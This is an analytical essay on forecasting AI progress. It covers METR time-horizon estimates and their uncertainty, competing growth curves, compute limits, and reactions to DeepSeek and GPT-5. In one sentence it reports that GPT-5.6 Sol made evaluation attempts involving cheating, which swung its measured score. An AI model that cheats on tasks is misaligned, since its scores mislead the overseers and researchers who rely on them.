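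A commenter on the Redwood Research post suggested that Greenblatt had changed his estimate too much because of one model, since OpenAI may not have been trying to release the strongest model it could. It might have wanted one small and cheap enough to put pressure on competitors' prices, or one that wouldn't alarm the public. Greenblatt replied that most of the change hadn't come from GPT-5. He had used the release as an occasion to write up how his views had changed over the whole year, and he acknowledged that a title saying so would have been more accurate.

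If the commenter's theory was right, GPT-5 was much weaker evidence against an acceleration. When a company deliberately releases smaller models than it could, its internal progress may accelerate while its releases stay on trend. The example with three forecasters gave an on-trend release a 0.25 chance under acceleration. If that chance is 0.5 instead, the release lowers the bullish forecaster's estimate from 47.5% to 46.7%, a drop of less than one point rather than nearly eight.

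But Greenblatt's reply holds up, because he had written much of his case before GPT-5 came out. In July he noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 fell somewhat short of what the fast scenario predicted, which OpenAI's pricing strategy can't explain. He also noted that OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering, and he had seen no sign of much better models from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He worried that he hadn't yet changed his estimates enough.

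### When a measurement is too imprecise to help

Forecasters see only an estimate of a model's true horizon. METR uses bootstrapping to give each estimate a 95% confidence interval. It repeatedly draws random samples of tasks from its collection, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the horizons expected under slow, steady and fast growth all fall within that range, the estimate gives little evidence about which growth rate is right.

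The table below starts from METR's original estimate for o3, 94 minutes on 16 April 2025, and extends it at four doubling times. The slowest corresponds to half the long-run rate, and the fastest is the one Kokotajlo took more seriously than Greenblatt did.

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 414 days | 1 h 54 min | 2 h 16 min |
| Doubling every 207 days | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 18 min |
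| Doubling every 122 days | 2 h 59 min | 5 h 32 min |
| Doubling every 85 days | 3 h 56 min | 9 h 35 min |
| METR's first estimate | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 95% interval | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |

GPT-5's horizon was exactly what the long-run rate implied, but all four predictions are inside its interval. Greenblatt had warned before the release that a two-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a three-hour one. The eight-hour horizon in his fast scenario, however, is well outside the interval. The measurement was therefore precise enough for the main question he used it to answer, but not to distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one.

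Even the exact match with the long-run rate disappeared when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January, using 228 tasks instead of the original 170. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 and o3's from 94 to 121, although neither model had changed. The step from o3 to GPT-5 now corresponds to a doubling every 137 days, compared with every 204 days on the old figures. The upper end of GPT-5's interval also rose, to eight hours, which makes the case against the fast scenario less clear-cut than it looked in August.

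The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is much less certain. The top of its first interval is eleven times the bottom, a span of three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On the table's figures, 3.5 hours would imply progress close to the long-run rate, while 6.5 hours would imply a doubling in less than four months.

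By a rough calculation, a forecaster could learn little from this point alone. The calculation assumes that measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches the interval. METR's record figure of 4 hours 49 minutes is then only about 1.2 times as likely if horizons double every 122 days as if they double every 207. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should move to 54% for the faster one. By the same method, GPT-5's first estimate had been about 1.3 times as likely under the slower rate.

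The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. According to *How to game the METR plot*, it also had only 14 between one and four hours, where most of the measured progress of 2025 took place, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, which moved Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed its interval to 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

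Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because the models share part of the error, but the same METR author saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Five days before Opus 4.5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an "on-trend" improvement. Opus 4.5's first estimate was nearly twice as long, but most of the Codex-Max interval, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, lies inside the Opus 4.5 interval.

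METR's 95% intervals don't account for some errors, because bootstrapping only repeats the analysis METR has chosen. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside those intervals. METR (2026) also found a mistake in its own curve fitting, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. An error that is larger for recent models can look like an acceleration.

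Scoring rules can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The two figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

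Combining results from many models helps in estimating the rate of growth, but helps less with its shape. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The trend only becomes clear over several years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four growth curves that matched METR's results about equally well. The average forecast for a one-month horizon was September 2028 under ordinary exponential growth and November 2027 under a superexponential curve, while a curve that levels off almost never reached one month.

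Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used much the same data to argue that a slowdown was plausible. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. They minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determine their curve. They did not present this as a firm forecast, and thought continued exponential growth was also plausible.

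Results from later models settled that question, which earlier results could not. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. Leading models had horizons of less than two hours in June 2025, so a curve with its midpoint then would level off below four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in 2026 was well above that, even under the stricter scoring.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt writes that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He didn't update much on this alone, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he saw AI systems complete software projects that would take people months. By April 2026, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 was back up from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

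## The level of a trend, its rate, and how long it will last

Greenblatt's estimates moved back and forth mainly because he changed his mind about how fast AI was improving. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can also be wrong about its current level and how long it will continue at the same rate. Errors in the level, rate and duration shift the arrival date by very different amounts, and a new release is much better evidence about the level than about the duration.

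### From a time horizon to a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it reaches a target on this date:

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 83.5 times the present horizon, or about 6.4 doublings (log₂ 83.5). Reaching it would take about 45 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 26 months if it doubles every four.

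Suppose the slower rate is right, and seven months later a new model has a horizon of 4 hours, just as the trend line predicted. That leaves 5.4 doublings, which will take 38 months. The wait is shorter only because seven months have passed, so the expected date is the same as before, and the forecaster has no new reason to change it.

A forecast date moves earlier when the forecaster learns that the present level is higher than they thought. If they find out today that the best model's horizon is 4 hours rather than 2, a doubling they expected to wait for has already happened. The date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is seven months at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

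Corrections to the level are often smaller than that. METR's correction to its curve fitting lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about a quarter of a doubling, or two months at the slower rate. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by two and a half to four months.

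Kwa and colleagues considered a far larger error, in which all their horizons were ten times too long. That would delay the date by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months. Even then, they predicted that in less than a decade AI agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks that take days or weeks.

Errors in the rate matter most when the target is far away. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four takes three months off each of the 6.4 doublings, which makes the date 19 months earlier. With a starting point of 16 hours, only 3.4 doublings would be left, and the same change would make the date ten months earlier.

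According to Metavert, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has the time horizon doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach one working month in June 2027, with the interval giving a range of March to October 2027. At the original rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would do so in April 2028.

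One release rarely changes the fitted rate by much. If 13 record-setting models, released six months apart, lay exactly on a line with a seven-month doubling time, doubling the last model's horizon would shorten the fitted doubling time to 6.7 months. Over 6.4 doublings, that difference adds up to less than two months.

A temporary change in the rate has a lasting effect on the level. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, works through a case in which horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. In those two years they double almost seven times instead of about three and a half, so they end up around ten times as long as they otherwise would have been. Every later milestone arrives two years sooner.

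The post's author expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and they couldn't keep up that pace once it took up a sizable share of their computing power. But in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly.

### When time passes without arrival

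People who say every year that advanced AI is "ten years away" are making their predicted date a year later each time. Ten years from 2026 is 2036, and ten years from 2027 is 2037. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months during that year, it became 3.3 times as long. Unless they also made their target 3.3 times as long, or decided that progress will be slower from now on, they have ignored a year of progress.

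The only consistent way to repeat the claim is to believe that the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, however long people have waited. A chance of just under 7% a year gives a median wait of ten years, and if the milestone hasn't arrived a year later, the median wait is still ten years. Radioactive atoms decay like this. But the belief is strange for anyone who follows a trend line, because it means that a year of progress doesn't bring the milestone any closer.

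Most timeline estimates lie somewhere between a fixed date and a constant chance each year. Suppose three forecasters all have a median at the start of 2032, and all they learn in 2027 is that the milestone didn't happen that year.

| Forecast at the start of 2027 | Median then | Median a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly within a few months of the start of 2032 | Start of 2032 | Start of 2032 |
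| Equally likely at any time from 2027 to 2036 | Start of 2032 | Mid-2032 |
| A 13% chance each year until it happens | Start of 2032 | Start of 2033 |

The second forecaster starts with ten equally likely years, and the median falls after five of them. Once 2027 has passed, nine years remain, and the median falls four and a half years into 2028–2036. The median date is now half a year later, although the wait is half a year shorter.

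A forecaster like this who still says "the start of 2032" in January 2028 has become more optimistic about the speed of AI progress, and needs a reason. An on-trend release during 2027 might be that reason if they had feared a slowdown. The release would move their median earlier and the passing year would move it later, so the two updates could roughly cancel and leave the median unchanged.

### Curves that agree until they part

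Releases provide less evidence about how long a trend will last than about its level or rate. If two hypotheses give a release the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however striking the model is. For example, suppose one forecaster expects the trend to continue until 2035 and another expects it to stop in 2028. Both expect on-trend releases before 2028, so those releases don't favor either forecast.

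In their paper of February 2026, Ge and colleagues offered a good example. Besides the simple S-curve, which would level off below four hours, they proposed a model with two parts. One part, b, stands for the abilities of the base model and the other, r, for its ability to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the horizon h depends on their product:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

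The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Because the parts multiply, the result can look like a single exponential for years, even if one part rises steeply while the other flattens. The paper includes a proof for a simplified case, a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. This product grows exponentially until the first midpoint, then at a falling percentage rate until the last, and then levels off. On this view, METR's straight line comes from a series of technologies and will continue only if people keep inventing new ones.

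When fitted to METR's data, the model's base part passed its midpoint in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning model came out, and its reasoning part would pass its own midpoint on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then began to level off. Neither the results published before the paper nor an on-trend release in the five months after it could do much to distinguish the two curves.

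Fitting past data more closely did not help either. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous, since their model has more parameters and they tested it on the data they fitted it to. Their simple S-curve fitted much better than both, with an error of 27, but it was the first to fail.

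A fairer method is to hide some of the data and see which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI capability, including the time horizon, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Like Ge and colleagues, Epoch's researchers linked the recent gains to reasoning models. The disagreement is about what happens when those gains run out, and data from before that point can't resolve it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either view, and say the answer depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. *Position*, a version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same argument and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

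The next results were above both of their curves. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), Scott Alexander shows that the first model released after the analysis landed far above the simple curve. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon was also about three times what the two-part model would have predicted. But METR's original exponential missed by just as much, because its prediction for February 2026 was still the same as the two-part model's. The result was evidence of faster growth than either had predicted, but it didn't show whether growth would flatten later.

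By a rough calculation, the two-part curve left little room for growth after Opus 4.6. At METR's original rate, the horizon would reach about seven hours in early July 2026. The reasoning part had just reached half its final height and the base part had nearly levelled off, so the curve could rise to little more than twice that, or around 15 hours, which is only about a third of a doubling above 12 hours. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially, using a set of tasks that now includes much longer ones.

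These results are evidence against the curve with the midpoints that Ge and colleagues estimated. They don't rule out a relay in general, since fitting the same formula to the new data could give a later plateau. But a forecaster who postpones the predicted plateau after every strong release should become less confident about when it will come.

Alexander lists other forecasters who kept predicting that a curve was about to flatten. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy analysts did the same for the growth of solar power. Both groups were right that the trend had to end eventually, but they had no good reason to think it would end just then. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. He also describes the airspeed record, which did flatten. It rose through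 several generations of engines and has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to build the next generation.

Evidence of a plateau can arrive late in an epidemic. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Knowledge from outside the case counts helped, because mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably came before then. Assuming a turning point close to the real one gave a much better estimate of the final size. For AI, the nearest equivalent is knowledge of what companies need to keep the trend going.

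### Limits on compute

The most obvious of these is compute, the computing power that companies use to train models and run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to the time horizon if the growth of compute slowed. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. Together these imply that

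future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. After allowing for differences in starting levels, a single slope for all the families and benchmarks explained about 90% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

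In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so it needs more doublings and more of them fall in the slow period.

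Until about 2028, a forecaster who believes this and one who extrapolates the old line expect nearly the same releases. An on-trend model in 2026 or 2027 therefore can't show which of their dates is right, though the dates are four years apart. Spending plans and the supply of chips and electricity are better evidence. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of compute would slow after 2030 because sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars, and Greenblatt also expected scarcer compute to slow the trend eventually.

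This makes some timeline estimates lopsided. Either companies reach the milestone soon, while compute is still growing fast, or they may need many years of smaller improvements to chips and algorithms. A forecaster's median could fall in the gap between these two groups of dates, where a small change in the expected level or rate could move the median by years.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a runaway process in which AI systems doing research improve AI software ever faster on a fixed supply of chips. Evidence from late 2026 makes the assumption harder to defend. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year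 before. The investigators thought AI automation was probably by far the largest reason progress was still so fast, though the public version of their report leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative.

Cotra's own calculation starts from the fact that progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. For capabilities to improve twice as fast through software alone, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments contribute about equally to improving algorithms, then with compute unchanged the speed-up is proportional to the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done. Because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, this uplift in researchers' output has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the present uplift is about tenfold.

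AI labour could thus make up for slower growth in compute, but only if the uplift it provides keeps rising. A forecaster estimating how long the fast trend will last should look at that uplift as well as the next point on the line. If the uplift rises faster than is needed to offset the slowdown in compute, the trend will end by bending upwards.

### How far a long record justifies extrapolating

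Many people have no confident view about chips, spending or AI labour, and want to know how much they can infer from the length of the record alone. METR's trend line has no theory behind it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to calculate the time horizons, so the exponential growth is purely an observation.

For someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that it will last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer probably hasn't arrived right at the end. In its usual mathematical form, if a trend has lasted t years, then

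chance that it ends within the next x years = x ÷ (t + x)

When x equals t, the chance is 50%, so the median remaining life equals the trend's present age. Alexander dates the rapid scaling of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote in 2026. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%.

By this rule, a longer run of on-trend results justifies extrapolating further, but the gain is slow. Another full year on trend lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 20%. A single on-trend release three weeks after the last one lowers it from 22.2% to 22.1%.

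The estimate from Lindy's law also depends heavily on when the trend began. A seven-month doubling time has to hold for 45 months to take the horizon from 2 hours to a working month, and a trend that has already lasted seven years has a 65% chance of lasting another 45 months. A four-month doubling time has to hold for only 26 months, but if that trend began in 2024, it was two years old in early 2026, which gives it a 48% chance. If growth did speed up in 2024, the seven-month trend ended then, after about five years. Lindy's law doesn't predict whether the next break will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

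Other technologies give a better idea of how forecast errors grow. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 technologies, many of which had become exponentially cheaper, as computer chips have under Moore's law. They modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They then tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with the actual costs.

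If the shocks are independent from year to year, which is simpler than the version they used, the error of a forecast has the variance

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many years of data were used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated rate. For a forecast four years ahead, the typical error is 3.5K with two years of data, 2.5K with seven and 2.3K with fourteen. With unlimited data, it would still be 2K.

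A random walk also changes how far the forecast date should move when a model misses the trend line. If models scatter around a fixed line, one with twice the predicted horizon is little evidence about the next, and the date should barely move. In a random walk every shock is permanent, so the same model brings the date forward by a full doubling time. Later models will show which description is right, because they will either fall back towards the old line or continue from the new level.

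## News for people who were not following the curve

The no-news argument also holds only if the forecaster had already extrapolated the trend and built it into their timeline estimate. Many people who react to a new model have done neither. They may have no trend line, or may judge the model by its name, its maker or the last version they tried. A release that one person expected can therefore surprise another, and both may be responding sensibly to what they knew beforehand.

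In January 2025 many people took a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for a sudden leap, and that August many took OpenAI's GPT-5 for a sign that progress had stalled. People who followed the trends called both models ordinary.

### DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

On Monday 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, the Nasdaq index by 3.1% and the power company Vistra by 28%. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, the week before, and its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. The company said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. Investors reasoned that if good models were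 that cheap, AI companies would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", while a manager at a fund that owned almost a million Nvidia shares thought the sell-off was an overreaction.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier, in its December paper on V3, but the market fell only after R1 and the app had made the company famous.

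In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. Researchers constantly find ways to get the same results from less computing power, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. From there he argued as follows:

1. The $6 million paid for one training run, so it should be compared with the cost of one American run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The billions in the headlines were what companies spent on everything, and DeepSeek itself reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.
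2. The leading American models were about a year old. At the usual rate, a new model of the same quality should cost three to four times less.
3. V3 wasn't quite as good. He put the gap at a factor of two, meaning that an American company could have trained a model of V3's quality for half the price of its best one.
4. Four times two is eight, so a model like V3 at an eighth of the price was "totally normal".

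He concluded that V3 was on trend at best. R1 impressed him less, because it added a stage of reinforcement learning that every company had so far spent little on, so small sums still bought large gains. He also expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, which would keep up demand for chips. He had thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and DeepSeek didn't change this, because his estimate already allowed for falling costs.

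The weakest number in the argument is the fourfold rate, which was a guess in an essay written after the release. In 2020 Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. That figure left out hardware and other savings, but anyone who relied on it would have expected V3 to be about 3.4 times cheaper and would have been surprised by eight times. The expected saving also depends on the time between models, and elsewhere in the essay Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. Over that period a fourfold annual rate gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling for quality. V3 was five times cheaper and on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, but more than eight times cheaper and somewhat ahead if Sonnet cost $50 million. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders couldn't check.

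They could check prices, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost developers about a tenth as much to use, a 6.3-fold fall per year. Prices aren't the same as training costs, but someone who had followed them had already seen a steeper drop than the one that shook the market.

*Anthropic CEO* (2025), an article by a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected to the comparison with Claude. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original was seven to ten months older than V3, but the later version was the one that was clearly better at coding. Combining the original's date with the later version's quality makes V3 look both later and weaker than it was. If V3 matched the original Sonnet, the factor of two disappears, and the trend accounts for a three- or fourfold saving at most.

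The article also pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model at the time, which gave its chief executive a motive for playing down R1. That is a good reason to check his numbers, but most of his argument holds up when checked, and the article accepted much of it. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum post that reproduced his essay, wondered whether he was deliberately saying little about R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained this sister model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark thought R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1. A researcher could learn from the method even if the cost was exactly what everyone expected.

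Trends other than cost also mattered. Hugging Face drew separate curves for open Chinese models and closed American ones, and the Chinese curve had just caught up. Amodei acknowledged that a Chinese company had, for the first time, been the first to show the expected fall in costs, and he called this geopolitically significant. He told ChinaTalk that the update for people only now noticing DeepSeek was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier. Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable developer in China, so even this was mostly old news to Anthropic.

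DeepSeek-V3 gave observers who had assumed that Chinese companies were far behind good reason to change their minds about competition and export controls. That doesn't by itself change when they should expect advanced AI to arrive. A closer race might bring that date forward by pushing companies to spend more, but V3's price isn't evidence that it will.

### GPT-5 and the stall that wasn't

Before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a picture from a Star Wars film, and at the launch he compared the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Marcus reports in *GPT-5* that traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut their estimate of OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour. The drop shows how high their hopes had been, but they were betting on OpenAI's lead over its rivals, which has little to do with how fast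 the field is advancing.

On the day GPT-5 launched, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that "AGI 2027" seemed increasingly remote. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, explained why progress might stall. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because companies made them larger and trained them on more text. When that stopped working so well, companies turned to refining existing models, which Newport compared to souping up a car instead of building a faster one. He expected this work to yield better products but no more great leaps, and asked whether AI was now about as good as it would be for a while.

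The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the public was making the opposite mistake to the one it had made over DeepSeek, and called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he judged GPT-5 to be a modest improvement on o3, a very large one on GPT-4, and "very much on trend". He agreed with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that GPT-5 was "not much of an update". Miles added that the trend was extreme, and that the world would change radically if it held.

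Much of the quarrel came down to which earlier model people had in mind. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, journalists compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. The article gives METR's time horizons for the main GPT models: 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and a little over two hours for GPT-5. Adding METR's original estimate for o3 gives three ways to measure the latest step:

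| | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 33-fold | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 27-fold | 6.1 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 months | 1.5-fold | 6.7 months |

GPT-5 would have astonished someone who had last tried a chatbot in the spring of 2023, but it would have seemed barely different to someone who had used o3 the day before. The pace was nearly the same in all three rows. Obsolete conceded a relative slowdown because the second step was 27 and the first was 33, but the second step also took five months less, so growth had become slightly faster.

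Progress also seemed to stall because scores on some benchmarks were already near the maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, which left GPT-5 only 14 points to gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with more room for improvement, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI, which Mowshowitz quotes, also pointed out that OpenAI released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas companies released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the second improvement in smaller steps.

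*Notes and updates on GPT-5* is by someone who says they are not a technical person and who had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They were disappointed, saw other people push their timelines back, and then decided that progress hadn't stalled after all. Their expectation came from the number in the model's name, which OpenAI chooses and which isn't tied to any measured size of improvement.

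Newport's mechanism deserves more weight than the mood on launch day. Mowshowitz accepted that making models bigger had become less effective relative to other methods, but said that earlier releases, including o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, had already shown this. He also considered GPT-5 a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had built it to be efficient and had not scaled it up much. Marcus insisted that it must be larger than GPT-4. Whoever was right, the recent points on the trend lines already came from models that relied on the newer methods. GPT-5 gave little evidence about whether those methods would soon stop producing gains, and therefore about how long the trend would last.

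Later models countered the worries about a stall within months. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026), a programmer of almost four decades, says that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 led him to stop writing code by hand. He quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that small improvements had carried the models across an "invisible capability line". Willison (2026) also published the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically have since. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, a year after the worries about a stall, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann Hypothesis and several other major results within ten days.

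Both critics now make a different claim. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport calls how fast programmers adopted AI agents stunning, but says that almost every breakthrough since the summer of 2025 has been in code or mathematics, and that programmers still struggle to use the tools well. In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's mass of new proofs could be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of a field where software can check the answers. In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer whose 1997 victory led to little else. He stressed that a gifted mathematician had guided Claude for months, and that the two had relied on a proof checker and a library of formal mathematics that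 have no equivalent in medicine or business.

The argument that AI's gains are narrow is serious, but it differs from the argument that AI has stopped improving, and the launch of GPT-5 gave little support to either. Even Marcus had not committed to a distant date for AGI. In a 2025 exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he offered 8 to 15 years as a range he might agree to.

### What to do after being surprised

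Suppose an investor in January 2025 assumed that training costs fall by a factor of 1.68 a year, and then read about DeepSeek-V3. They could treat it as a one-off jump by an unusually clever company and keep the old rate. They would then expect rivals to struggle to match DeepSeek, and costs to fall by a factor of 4.7 over the next three years. Or they could look back through several years of prices and training costs and learn that a fourfold fall per year was normal. They would then expect rivals to catch up soon, as Amodei predicted, and costs to fall by a factor of 64 over the same three years.

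The second response is a much bigger change of mind, and most of the evidence for it comes from the older models. V3 only prompted the investor to look at them. A newcomer can therefore be right to move their timeline a long way in the week of an on-trend release, even though the release itself adds little evidence. They should then expect the next on-trend release to move them much less. If each new model still shocks them, they have been reacting to individual releases and haven't yet learned the trend.

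People who were not following the curve should also ask why they weren't. Often they only look at AI when it makes the news, and the news is a poor sample of releases. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it was the first model to let users read its reasoning, an interface choice unrelated to its cost or ability. Someone who learns about AI only from such episodes will see a few apparent leaps and a few apparent failures, and miss the many ordinary models in between. Whatever kept them from noticing the fall in costs has probably hidden other trends as well, so correcting the one number that surprised them isn't enough. Carlsmith's soldiers have a different problem, because they knew about the trenches but hadn't taken them in.

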